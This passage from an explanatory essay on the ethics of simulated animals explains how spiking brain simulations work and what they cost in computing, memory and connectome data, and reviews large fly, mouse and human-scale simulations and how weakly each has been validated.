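Webb accepts the point about consistency. He eats meat and thinks animal testing is worth it on balance, and he notes that scientists have bred, etherised and used uncountable millions of living fruit flies. He says it would be absurd to stop the demonstrations. He wants people to begin to practise respect, gratitude and even forgiveness towards the fly, "even in very small ways", perhaps with new rituals. He also sees a small chance that software descended from today's fly connectome will one day be sentient, and would like people to have better habits by then.

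His position resembles an older view about animals, which Sandberg describes in a passage quoted in Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*. On that view, people have no duties to animals themselves, but should treat them well because cruelty to animals affects how people treat one another. For the Doom fly, the argument assumes that people who are careless with a virtual fly will be more careless with a virtual cat or with sentient software. Webb gives no evidence for this. Players have killed simulated creatures in video games for decades, and most seem to know the difference between those and real ones. The fly might be different because its wiring came from an animal, or because players may be unsure whether it feels anything.

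## How detailed simulations work and what they cost

Premise 2 of the argument for simulated animals is that the model reproduces whatever makes the animal sentient. Judging whether a particular model does this requires knowing what its program calculates. Most brain simulations follow the same procedure and differ mainly in how much of each neuron they represent. Extra detail can bring a model closer to the animal, but it takes more computing power and much more data.

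### One step of a simulation

A typical program moves forward in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so it needs 10,000 steps to simulate one second of brain activity. At each step, it does the following:

1. It calculates every neuron's new voltage from the old voltage and the currents that flow into and out of the cell.
2. It finds the neurons that have just fired a spike.
3. It looks up those neurons' connections and delivers the spikes to their targets, usually after a short delay that represents the signal's travel time.
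4. It updates the synapses. Currents that earlier spikes started fade a little, and if the model can learn, some synapses become stronger or weaker.

The connectome lists which neurons each neuron sends signals to. An embodied simulation also converts some of the neural activity into muscle forces, calculates how the body moves, and uses what the body then senses as input for the next step.

### Point neurons

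The simplest common model of a spiking cell is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron with a single equation for its voltage:

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V<sub>rest</sub>) + R × I

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, dV/dt is its rate of change, and V<sub>rest</sub> is its value when the cell receives no input. I is the incoming current and R is the membrane's electrical resistance, so a steady current would eventually raise the voltage by R × I. The time constant τ determines how quickly the voltage responds. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike, sets V to a reset value and usually holds it there for a couple of milliseconds.

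For a step of length Δt, the program calculates:

V(next) = V + (Δt/τ) × (V<sub>rest</sub> − V + R × I)

Suppose a neuron rests at −70 millivolts and fires at −50, τ is 20 milliseconds, and R × I is 25 millivolts. The first 0.1-millisecond step raises the voltage by 0.005 × 25, or 0.125 millivolts. Later steps raise it by less because the leak grows. The neuron reaches its threshold after about 320 steps, or 32 milliseconds, then fires and starts again. If R × I were only 15 millivolts, the voltage would level off at −55 and the neuron would never fire.

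Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this model needs only 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond. But it leaves out much of what real neurons do, such as firing in bursts or changing their threshold. The Izhikevich model adds a second variable for the cell's recovery, which lets it produce bursts and several other firing patterns, but it still doesn't represent ion channels or the cell's shape.

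A network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons uses the same equation for a cell that detects a burn and a cell that moves a leg. The two cells differ only in their connections and perhaps in a few constants. The network leaves out any other property of the cells that an animal's pain might depend on.

### Ion channels

A real spike occurs because charged atoms, called ions, pass through channels in the membrane that open and close with the voltage. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured these currents in the giant axon of the squid and published a model of them in 1952. Their equation for the membrane is:

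C × dV/dt = I − g<sub>Na</sub>m³h(V − E<sub>Na</sub>) − g<sub>K</sub>n⁴(V − E<sub>K</sub>) − g<sub>L</sub>(V − E<sub>L</sub>)

C is the membrane's capacitance, the charge needed to change the voltage by a given amount, and I is again the incoming current. The other three terms are the currents through sodium channels (Na), potassium channels (K) and a constant leak (L). Each g is a maximum conductance, or how easily that current flows when every channel is open. Each E is the voltage at which that current stops and reverses.

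The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and represent gates inside the channels. A sodium channel conducts only when three m gates and one h gate are open, which is why the equation contains m³h. If m is 0.5 and h is 0.6, then 0.5³ × 0.6, or 7.5%, of the sodium channels are open. Each gate has its own equation, for example:

dm/dt = α<sub>m</sub>(V) × (1 − m) − β<sub>m</sub>(V) × m

Here α<sub>m</sub> is the rate at which closed m gates open and β<sub>m</sub> is the rate at which open ones close. Both rates depend on the voltage, and this dependence produces the spike. A small rise in voltage opens m gates, sodium flows in, and the voltage rises further, which opens more gates. Soon afterwards, the h gates close, the potassium channels open, and the voltage falls again.

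The programmer of an integrate-and-fire network writes in a threshold and a reset, whereas in the Hodgkin-Huxley model both follow from the behaviour of the channels. The Hodgkin-Huxley model can also represent causes that a point neuron lacks, such as local anaesthetics blocking sodium channels. A modeller can imitate this by reducing g<sub>Na</sub> until the cell stops firing. The model takes a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

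### Compartments

Neurons have long branches, and the voltage at the tip of a branch can differ from the voltage in the cell body. A compartmental model divides the cell into connected pieces, each with its own voltage and channels. For piece number j, the equation is:

C<sub>j</sub> × dV<sub>j</sub>/dt = I<sub>syn,j</sub> − I<sub>ion,j</sub> + Σ<sub>k</sub> g<sub>jk</sub>(V<sub>k</sub> − V<sub>j</sub>)

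I<sub>syn,j</sub> is the current from synapses on piece j, and I<sub>ion,j</sub> is the sum of its channel currents, calculated as in the Hodgkin-Huxley equation. The last term adds up the currents from each neighbouring piece k. Current flows from the higher voltage to the lower, and g<sub>jk</sub> measures how easily it flows between pieces j and k.

Compartments affect what a model neuron computes. A point neuron adds up its inputs regardless of where they arrive. In a branched neuron, several inputs close together on one branch can set off a local spike, which gives them a larger effect than the same inputs spread over the whole cell. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments may capture the main interactions in many situations, while highly detailed models use hundreds or more. They consider it unresolved how much of this detail a faithful emulation needs.

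An even more detailed simulation would track the atoms that make up the channels. Programs that do this can usually simulate only billionths of a second, or a few millionths on the fastest machines, whereas a channel can take milliseconds to open. Nobody can simulate even one neuron this way long enough to see it do anything, but these programs can supply values for the simpler models.

### Synapses and learning

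In the crudest models, an arriving spike simply makes the target's input jump by a fixed amount. Real synaptic currents rise and fade, and many modellers represent this with what they call an alpha function:

g(t) = g<sub>max</sub> × (t/τ<sub>s</sub>) × e<sup>1 − t/τ<sub>s</sub></sup>

Here t is the time since the spike arrived, g(t) is the synapse's conductance, e is about 2.718, and g<sub>max</sub> is the peak conductance, reached when t equals the time constant τ<sub>s</sub>. The current is g(t) × (E<sub>syn</sub> − V), where E<sub>syn</sub> is the voltage towards which the synapse pulls the cell. The synapse is excitatory if E<sub>syn</sub> is high and inhibitory if it is low.

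Synapses also weaken temporarily with repeated use. The Tsodyks-Markram model gives each synapse a store of transmitter that shrinks with each spike and refills over time. If each spike releases half of what is left, three spikes in quick succession release 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the full store.

Learning requires synaptic changes that last for hours or longer. A common rule strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. More realistic rules track calcium inside the cell. A model that learns from reward or punishment, as a fly does, also needs a signal such as dopamine to control which synapses change.

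### What the models leave out

| Neuron model | Operations per simulated millisecond | What it adds | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4–40 | Voltage, threshold and reset | Bursts, ion channels, cell shape |
| Izhikevich | 10–40 with coarse steps, up to thousands with fine ones | Bursts and other firing patterns | Ion channels, cell shape |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | A few hundred to over 1,000 | Sodium and potassium channels | Cell shape |
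| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | About five times as many | Separate events in different branches | Fine branches, most chemistry inside the cell |

None of these neuron models includes neuromodulators, glia, gap junctions or lasting changes to synapses unless a modeller adds them. The main obstacle to adding them is missing data rather than arithmetic. Gap junctions, pores that let current pass directly from one neuron to another, need only another g(V<sub>k</sub> − V<sub>j</sub>) term, like the one that links two compartments. But electron microscope images rarely show where gap junctions are, so a connectome may not list them.

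Neuromodulators are a similar case. A modeller could multiply one of a cell's conductances by the concentration of dopamine around it. Dopamine levels change slowly compared with spikes, so updating the concentration a thousand times a second would add little computation. But the modeller would also have to know where the dopamine spreads, which receptors each cell has and what they do. Schons writes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that this knowledge is missing partly because nobody has a reliable way to track such molecules over long periods. He also notes that researchers have not yet traced glia across a whole connectome and understand little of what glia contribute to the brain's computations.

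A model can therefore need far more computation without including more of what may matter for feeling. For example, a fly simulation could have a thousand compartments per neuron and still leave out neuromodulators, which a much simpler model could represent at least roughly.

### Counting the operations

The cost of a simulation has two main parts, one for the neurons and one for the spikes that pass between them:

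operations per second = N × K × a/Δt + N × r × S × b

N is the number of neurons, K is the number of compartments per neuron, a is the number of operations per compartment per step, and 1/Δt is the number of steps per second. In the second part, r is the number of spikes each neuron fires per second, S is the number of synapses it sends each spike through, and b is the number of operations each time a spike reaches a synapse. The result is the computing speed, in FLOP/s, needed to simulate the brain in real time.

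Zanichelli and colleagues give about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre for a mouse. A brain of 440 cubic millimetres would therefore have 220 billion synapses, or about 3,100 for each of its 70 million neurons. If, for illustration, each neuron fires ten times a second and each arriving spike takes ten operations, the synapses require 310,000 operations per neuron per second. At 10,000 steps per second, a point neuron that takes four operations per step adds 40,000, for a total of 350,000. Five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments that each take 80 operations per step would instead add 4 million, for a total of 4.3 million.

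This is close to the range Schons gives for a mouse neuron, 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s. Multiplying his range by 70 million neurons gives 0.02 to 0.28 petaFLOP/s, where a petaFLOP/s is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. He also gives 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, or 1 to 2 terabytes in total. These numbers are rough, and elsewhere in the same guide his figures for a single neuron range from 50,000 to 10 million operations per second.

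Synapses account for nearly nine-tenths of the arithmetic in the point-neuron version of this example, while neurons account for more than nine-tenths in the five-compartment version. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024) expect a similar shift as models improve. Synapses use most of the computing resources in today's largest simulations, but branches and learning might eventually make neurons use more than synapses do.

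### Two estimates for the same mouse

Zanichelli and colleagues write in their web summary that simulating a mouse brain needs 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s. That is about 18 to 500 times the estimate above, although the memory requirement is the same. Schons co-wrote the survey, so the gap is unlikely to come from a disagreement about the mouse brain.

The probable explanation is in the survey's hardware chapter, where Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish two ways to run a simulation. A time-based program updates every neuron and synapse at every step, even if nothing has happened there. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. It can do this because synaptic current fades between spikes according to a known formula, so the program can work out all the fading since the last spike in a single calculation.

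A time-based mouse simulation updates each of 220 billion synapses 10,000 times a second, for a total of 2.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> updates per second. At two to five operations per update, this comes to 4.4 to 11 petaFLOP/s, almost exactly the published range. The lower estimate fits a program that updates synapses only when spikes arrive, because a synapse that receives ten spikes a second then needs ten updates instead of 10,000.

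The event-driven method therefore looks much better, but its advantage depends on the brain and the model. The advantage shrinks when many neurons fire at high rates, because the program must then track a huge number of events. The method also saves little computation on Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, whose voltage changes continuously. The survey's event-driven estimate for its more detailed model still assumes that those neurons are updated at every step, so the savings come only from the synapses.

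The same calculation for a fly and a human gives the figures below. They assume the simulation runs in real time and cover models ranging from point neurons to neurons with five compartments. None of the models includes neuromodulators, glia or long-term learning.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 50 million | 220 billion | About 270 trillion |
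| Speed, updating synapses only at spikes | 0.01–0.6 teraFLOP/s | 0.02–0.28 petaFLOP/s | 0.03–0.34 exaFLOP/s |
| Speed, updating synapses at every step | 1–3 teraFLOP/s | 5–10 petaFLOP/s | About 10 exaFLOP/s |
| Memory | 0.25–0.5 gigabytes | 1–2 terabytes | 1–3 petabytes |

A teraFLOP/s is 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second and an exaFLOP/s is 10<sup>18</sup>. The mouse figures in the last two rows, and the human ones, come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The fly figures use the fly's own ratio of about 360 synapses per neuron and the 5 to 10 bytes per synapse implied by the mouse's memory figure.

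The human column is the least certain because it assumes that human neurons have as many synapses as mouse neurons. Schons guesses an average of about 2,000 per human neuron, while Wang and Aimone use 10<sup>15</sup> synapses for the whole brain, which is more than 10,000 per neuron. The necessary level of detail is far more uncertain. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s for a human brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues still call the requirements "radically uncertain".

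The uncertainty matters less for the fly. Even if each neuron needed a thousand compartments instead of five, simulating the neurons would take about 0.1 petaFLOP/s, which one modern processor can supply.

### Why memory limits large simulations

A computer can do arithmetic only on numbers it has fetched from memory. Updating a synapse takes a few operations but may require reading and writing several bytes, so a processor can easily spend most of its time waiting for data.

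This problem has grown because computer parts have improved at different rates. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has tripled roughly every two years, while the speed at which memory supplies data has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of the links between chips by 1.4. Over twenty years, those rates multiply arithmetic speed by about 59,000, memory speed by 110 and link speed by 29, a gap engineers call the memory wall.

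Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than computing speed. The Japanese Earth Simulator of 2004 could do 41 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second and had 10 terabytes of memory. The American supercomputer El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast but has only 540 times as much memory.

A mouse simulation takes up 1 to 2 terabytes, which is too much for one processor to hold. The largest processor that Schons mentions, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so four to eight of them could hold the model. But to run in real time, a time-based program has to read all that data 10,000 times a second, or 10 to 20 petabytes per second. If each processor can read 8 terabytes per second, the program would need 1,250 to 2,500 processors, although far fewer could do the arithmetic.

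Schons estimates that a mouse simulation with the simplest neurons would take about 20 GPUs, the graphics chips that also run most AI systems, and a human one about 20,000. He warns that the chips would spend most of their time moving data. At 8 terabytes per second each, 20 chips would read 160 terabytes per second, so a time-based mouse simulation would run roughly 60 to 125 times slower than a living mouse brain. An event-driven program would read perhaps 10 to 20 terabytes per second at ten spikes per neuron, so memory speed alone would not prevent it from running in real time.

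### Communication between processors

When a brain model is split across several processors, they also have to exchange spikes. A neuron on one chip may have targets on hundreds of others, and no chip can safely advance its part of the simulation until it has received the spikes that affect its neurons.

Suppose that one exchange of spikes between chips takes half a millisecond. If the program exchanges spikes after every 0.1-millisecond step, it needs at least five seconds to simulate each second of brain activity. Its slowdown factor, the computing time divided by the biological time simulated, is therefore at least 5. Faster arithmetic would not reduce this minimum, and adding processors might raise it, since more of them would have to exchange messages. If every connection between chips has a delay of at least a millisecond, the program can exchange spikes once every ten steps instead,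 which reduces the waiting to half a second for each second of brain activity.

The brain's wiring makes communication harder to organise. As Wang and Aimone explain, connections are dense within a neighbourhood and sparse over long distances. A good program keeps neighbouring neurons on the same chip, but some long connections always have to run between chips.

One human-scale simulation, which ran on more than 14,000 GPUs, reduced the number of direct connections by dividing the GPUs into groups. GPUs exchanged spikes directly only within their group, and one machine in each group forwarded messages to the other groups. If 100 processors all communicate directly, there are 4,950 pairs. Dividing them into ten groups of ten reduces this to 495, with 450 pairs inside the groups and 45 between the forwarding machines. The program also overlapped sending, computing and receiving to reduce waiting.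 Even so, according to Schons, communication was the main reason the simulation ran about 120 times slower than a brain.

The fly simulation avoids nearly all of this because the model fits comfortably on one chip. Faster arithmetic alone would do little to speed up a mammal simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis that found memory speed and the delay between chips to be the main bottlenecks for every kind of neuron model it tested, from point neurons to compartmental ones.

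### Processors, GPUs and neuromorphic machines

An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a small number of powerful cores that can each follow different instructions. This suits models with many kinds of neuron and irregular branches. NEURON, a widely used program for compartmental models, has traditionally run on CPUs. But CPUs do relatively few operations at once, so large models run slowly or need a supercomputer.

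A GPU has thousands of simple units that apply the same instruction to many numbers, so it is very fast when a million neurons follow the same equation. Newer programs for GPUs, such as Jaxley, can also calculate how each parameter affects the model's errors, which helps modellers adjust thousands of parameters together. GPUs are less efficient when neurons differ or connect irregularly, as they do in animals. Wang and Aimone note that the human-scale simulation used simplified, uniform neurons, and they expect that improving models will increasingly conflict with making simulators faster. Modellers who use GPUs therefore have a reason to leave out the diversity of cells that a faithful emulation would need.

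Neuromorphic machines address the memory wall by placing memory close to the circuits that use it and computing mostly when spikes arrive. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Hala Point, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has over 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

Hala Point has 16 times as many neurons as a mouse but only a little over half as many synapses. Its neurons average about 110 synapses each, compared with 3,100 in the mouse estimate. So a machine with more neurons than a mouse could still have too few synapses for a mouse's connectome. Event-driven machines are also a poor fit for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. Under integrated information theory, the choice of machine might affect whether a simulation feels anything, but it matters for premise 2 only because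 it limits which models people can run.

### How many flies fit on one chip

If simulated animals can suffer, it matters how many there are, and there could be many simulated flies. If one fly model takes 0.25 to 0.5 gigabytes, about 600 to 1,200 fit in a processor with 288 gigabytes of memory. This assumes 50 million synapses per fly, no variables for learning, no simulated bodies, and no memory set aside for anything else. Using the newer map of the male fly, which has 125 million connections, would reduce the number to roughly 230 to 460. Using the mouse's 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron instead would reduce it to between 68 and 137.

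Whether a thousand simulated flies would run in real time depends on the model. Schons says one such chip can reach 0.1 petaFLOP/s. At that speed, event-driven simulations of a thousand flies with point neurons would need about a tenth of the chip's arithmetic capacity to run in real time. With five compartments per neuron, they would run about six times slower than real flies.

Copies with identical wiring take even less memory if their synapses never change, because they can all share one stored connectome. Each copy needs its own memory only for the current state of its neurons. At 20 bytes per neuron, that is 2.8 megabytes, so about 100,000 flies would fit. Computing speed would then be the limit. At 0.1 petaFLOP/s, around 10,000 flies could run in real time if the program used the chip's full capacity, which real programs rarely do.

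These counts are highest for the models with the weakest case for having a fly's feelings. Simulated flies that share one fixed set of synapses cannot learn to avoid anything. To learn from its own history, each fly needs its own synapses, which brings the count back down to hundreds or about a thousand.

### The price of a connectome

A computer that can run a fly model costs little compared with the model's data. The first worm connectome, from the 1980s, cost about $16,500 per neuron. According to Schons, the cost per neuron has fallen to about $214 for the fruit fly and $100 for zebrafish larvae, but it is still around $1,000 for rodents. At those rates, mapping a fly's 140,000 neurons costs about $30 million, and mapping a mouse's 70 million would cost about $70 billion.

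Most of the money pays people to correct the software's tracing. Proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, which adds up to about 33 years of full-time work for a whole fly brain. A complex mouse neuron can take 40 hours. In a 2023 report that Schons describes, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years, and the whole project could take 17 years.

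Better software may have made that estimate out of date. Google's PATHFINDER system reportedly lets a proofreader get through 84 times as much tissue in the same time, which would cut the work for a mouse brain from roughly 100,000 person-years to about 1,200. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that others still have to confirm the result on different kinds of data. In their short summary of the survey, they project a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, or around $70 million for a mouse. That seems optimistic, since the cost for rodents would have to fall a thousandfold in a few years.

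Storing the scan images is expensive but manageable. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a mouse brain of 440 cubic millimetres contains 4.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> image points. At one byte each, they fill 0.44 exabytes (440,000 terabytes), at least 200,000 times the memory needed to run the finished model. Compression could reduce this greatly, since one method has shrunk such images 128-fold without spoiling the later tracing. Without compression, a human brain would take more than a zettabyte, over a thousand times as much as the mouse brain.

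Electron microscopes produce grey images that show a cell's shape but little of its chemistry. In expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue with a gel until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. They can also attach coloured labels to particular molecules, which could show which receptors and transmitters each cell has. The method might also make neurons easier to trace, because researchers can give each one its own combination of proteins as a barcode. For premise 2, the chemical labels may matter more than any cost savings, since they could supply some of the information about neuromodulators that wiring diagrams lack.

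### Why data are the main bottleneck

A complete connectome wouldn't give the values of τ, g<sub>Na</sub> and the other constants in the equations. Schons says a detailed neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable parameters, which makes 7 billion for a fly. Modellers have to estimate these values from recordings of living animals, but no recordings exist for most neurons.

The best recordings of neural activity cover about half of the neurons in *C. elegans*, around 1% in flies and 1–2% in mice. In zebrafish larvae, they cover up to 80%, but only about once a second, which is far too slow to show individual spikes. Schons calculates that a full recording of a mouse brain would need 14 billion measurements per second (70 million neurons, 200 times each). Present methods can record about a million neurons 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements per second, or 1/700 of what is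 needed.

Even good recordings may not determine a model's parameters, because different combinations of values can produce the same activity. A neuron with strong excitation and strong inhibition might fire just as often as one with weak excitation and weak inhibition. The two would respond differently to a drug that blocked inhibition, but a modeller who had only recorded the neuron without the drug could not tell which combination was right. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experiments that switch neurons on and off and measure the effects. They also want wiring and activity data from the same individual, which are still very rarely available together.

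For brains too large to record, modellers may be able to infer some values from anatomy. One study found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. If similar relationships hold for other properties, a labelled connectome could replace many of the missing recordings. Schons considers this the most promising route to a mouse emulation but admits it might fail entirely.

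In their short summary, Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to better models is data, "not hardware or algorithms". The history of worm simulation supports this. According to Schons, a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as *C. elegans* has, and the worm's wiring has been available since 1986, yet nobody has produced a convincing digital worm. For a mouse, hardware is also a barrier, since memory and communication would still be serious problems even with the data.

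Schons budgets about $100 million for a faithful emulation of an insect brain. This includes $25 million for recordings from 50 animals, $50 million for their connectomes, and $10 million for the virtual body and experiments on neuromodulation. He lists the cost of the computer as negligible. He thinks further experiments of unknown scope are probably needed on the growth and pruning of connections and on the interacting systems of neuromodulators, and he declines to guess their cost.

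## The largest simulations and what they were tested against

Computing power is easier to get than data about living neurons, so the largest brain simulations have grown much faster than the evidence that they resemble any animal. In 2009, IBM researchers ran a network with a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses, a size they compared to a cat's cortex. In 2015, a team in Switzerland published one of the most detailed reconstructions of brain tissue so far, with 31,000 neurons. The smaller model is more useful for judging premise 2 because the team tested it against experiments on real tissue.

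### The Blue Brain reconstruction

*Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015), by Henry Markram and colleagues at the Blue Brain Project, describes a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a two-week-old rat's cortex, in an area that handles touch. The model has compartmental neurons and about 37 million synapses. The team filled a virtual block with cell shapes traced from real neurons and found where branches came close enough to touch. They then removed contacts until the rest matched measured statistics, so the wiring does not exactly reproduce that of any individual rat.

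The team set the properties of the cells and synapses mostly from measurements of single cells and pairs of cells. They then checked whether the whole network behaved like living cortex in experiments they had not used to adjust it, and in a number of cases it did. This is stronger evidence than a close fit to the data used for adjustment, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost anything. But the tests covered the activity of a small block of tissue that had no body and lacked most of the fibres that would normally reach it from the rest of the brain.

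Detail also makes even small models slow. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain models, reports that simulating ten minutes of activity in a more recent detailed model of the same rat area takes about six days on 120 processors, or about 860 times as long as the activity itself.

### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese partners announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. They ran it on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a rival simulator, reports that the run used 145,728 of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine.

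Anton Arkhipov, who led the American side, told GeekWire (2025) that each neuron has hundreds of compartments and that one second of brain activity took no more than 32 seconds to compute. He said that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than the brain, even when they are much smaller. Feng and colleagues report that the program ran at about 7.3 petaFLOP/s, under 2% of Fugaku's maximum. Running it in real time would therefore take up to 234 petaFLOP/s, far more than the 5 to 10 that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a whole mouse brain with simpler neurons.

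The simulated neurons have 15 types of ion channel and a changing level of calcium, according to the University of Electro-Communications' Japanese announcement, *世界で最も精緻な仮想脳シミュレーションの一つが脳研究のあり方を変えようとする* (2025). But the run used a "perisomatic" model, according to Neulite's *Publication*, a page from the makers of the simulation program. Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations* explains that this model places the main ion channels around the cell body and replaces the real axon with a simplified one. The branches then mostly conduct current passively and can't produce the local spikes that occur in a living neuron's branches, so the hundreds of compartments add less realism than a reader might expect.

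The wiring comes from an atlas of which regions of the mouse brain send fibres to which others, compiled from experiments on many mice. The atlas does not show which neuron connects to which. In the public version of the program, a modeller sets rules for connecting groups of neurons, and the software places each synapse at random. That version also accepts only a constant electric current as input, so it cannot receive a changing signal from a simulated eye or paw.

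Arkhipov describes the run as a demonstration of technical feasibility, and says that building such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate." The simulation shows the cortex at rest, with no synaptic plasticity, neuromodulators or detailed sensory input. He says that adding these properly would require much more data, but that researchers could already test rough versions. In a May 2026 review of progress towards brain emulation, the Allen Institute said that scientists had models of certain regions of the mouse brain, and gave the example of a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons.

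### Human-scale runs

The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the human brain's neurons in a fairly regular structure, which makes it an attractive target for a large simulation. In 2020, Hiroshi Yamaura, Jun Igarashi and Tadashi Yamazaki simulated a human-sized cerebellum on the K computer, Fugaku's predecessor. The model had 68 billion point neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. It ran 578 times slower than real time, so simulating a minute of activity would take nearly ten hours.

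Researchers tested a large simulation of the cerebellum on the optokinetic response, a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene. The model's neurons produced plausible activity, like that recorded in animals. This test comes closer to behaviour than those used for most other large simulations, but such a reflex is little evidence of feeling. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons but does not seem to contribute to experience, so a simulation could include most of a brain's neurons and still leave out the parts that matter for sentience.

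*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2024), by Wenlian Lu and colleagues, describes the Digital Twin Brain, a model of the whole human brain with 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran 65 to 118.8 times slower than real time on 14,012 GPUs. Its neuron count is about right for a human, but Wang and Aimone point out that it has only about a tenth of the brain's synapses. They also say that no earlier simulation of this size had combined measured biological constraints with a cognitive task. Lu and colleagues tested the model by comparing its activity with scans of people's brains at rest and during a task in which people evaluated what they saw.

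### Why a match with brain scans is weak evidence

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which rises and falls with the activity of nearby neurons. A scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and records one value for each every second or so.

Lu and colleagues used scans to set the large-scale wiring and then to adjust the model. Roughly, the method works like this:

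1. For each region, the program draws the strengths of the synapses from a probability distribution with a few adjustable settings.
2. It runs the network, adds up the activity in each region, and uses a model of blood flow to predict what a scanner would record.
3. It compares the prediction with the real scan, changes the settings to reduce the error, and continues.

The team then reported a high correlation between the simulated and real signals. Correlation measures how closely two signals rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If a scanner records 1, 2 and 3 while the model predicts 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is 1, although every prediction is ten times too high. The program had also adjusted the model to match scans, so a good match partly shows that the adjustment worked.

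A more serious problem is that each voxel contains so many neurons. In Feng and colleagues' human model, an average voxel of cortex has about 870,000. If these neurons fire 870,000 spikes in a second, each might have fired once, or a tenth of them might have fired ten times while the rest stayed silent. The scan could look much the same in both cases. If some cells in a voxel respond to a burn and their neighbours respond to harmless warmth, a model that swapped the two groups' activity could match the scan just as well, even though the difference might matter a great deal to the person in the scanner.

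The scans also contain far too few measurements to determine so many synapses. For example, 500 scans of 20,000 voxels would give 10 million numbers, or about one for every 4.8 million synapses in the Digital Twin Brain. The method therefore estimates a few settings for each region and draws everything else at random. Wang and Aimone say that such experiments can describe the brain only "in broad strokes".

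Much simpler models, which use a few equations for each brain region, also reproduce correlations in brain activity, so a high correlation with scans gives little reason to think that the neurons inside each region are simulated correctly. Chalmers allows that a description coarser than single neurons might capture the organisation that matters for experience. If so, matching the activity of whole regions would be better evidence for premise 2 than it seems, but simulating most of the 86 billion neurons would be unnecessary, and a simpler model would need much less computing power.

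### CerebroSim and the plans for JUPITER

The largest run so far is probably CerebroSim, which Feng and colleagues described in September 2026. It has 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many synapses as the Digital Twin Brain. It ran on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen, and the main phase took about 2,900 seconds of computation. Feng and colleagues do not state how much brain activity this covered, so readers cannot calculate the slowdown factor from their paper.

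Their wiring starts from diffusion imaging, a type of scan that estimates the paths of large bundles of fibres. If D<sub>ij</sub> is the estimated strength of the path from voxel i to voxel j, the share of voxel i's outgoing connections that go to voxel j is:

P<sub>ij</sub> = D<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>k</sub> D<sub>ik</sub>

For example, if the paths from one voxel to three others have strengths of 6, 3 and 1, those three receive 60%, 30% and 10% of its connections. The program then picks the individual neurons at random, and draws the strength and delay of each synapse from a bell curve. The synapses never change, because Feng and colleagues think there is too little evidence to set rules for learning across a whole brain.

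Random wiring can also save memory. A program that generates random numbers from the same starting value, or seed, always gets the same sequence. CerebroSim can therefore discard a neuron's synapses and regenerate them whenever the neuron fires. In a test on less than 1% of the brain, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to about a fifth of its previous level. The method works only because the synapses contain no information about a particular brain. Nobody knows a seed that would generate a real mouse's connectome, so a program that copied a mouse would have to store its wiring.

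The evidence that CerebroSim resembles a brain is slight. Feng and colleagues show the firing times of 5,638 of its neurons, about one in 15 million, for a normal version and a version with epilepsy. They describe the normal activity as stable and the epileptic activity as more irregular and clustered, but do not compare either with recordings of single neurons. They also acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of such simulations and fMRI signals, and hope that better models of blood flow will reduce it.

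Another human-scale project is based on JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) estimate that JUPITER could hold a network of 20 billion neurons, about as many as the human cortex has, and 100 trillion synapses. Their largest runs used 1,024 GPUs of a different supercomputer, Leonardo, and simulated a randomly connected test network of about 230 million neurons. For larger sizes, they had a few GPUs build their own share of the network without simulating any activity. Futurism's *Computer Brain* made a broader claim, reporting that a team had demonstrated a network of about 20 billion neurons on JUPITER.

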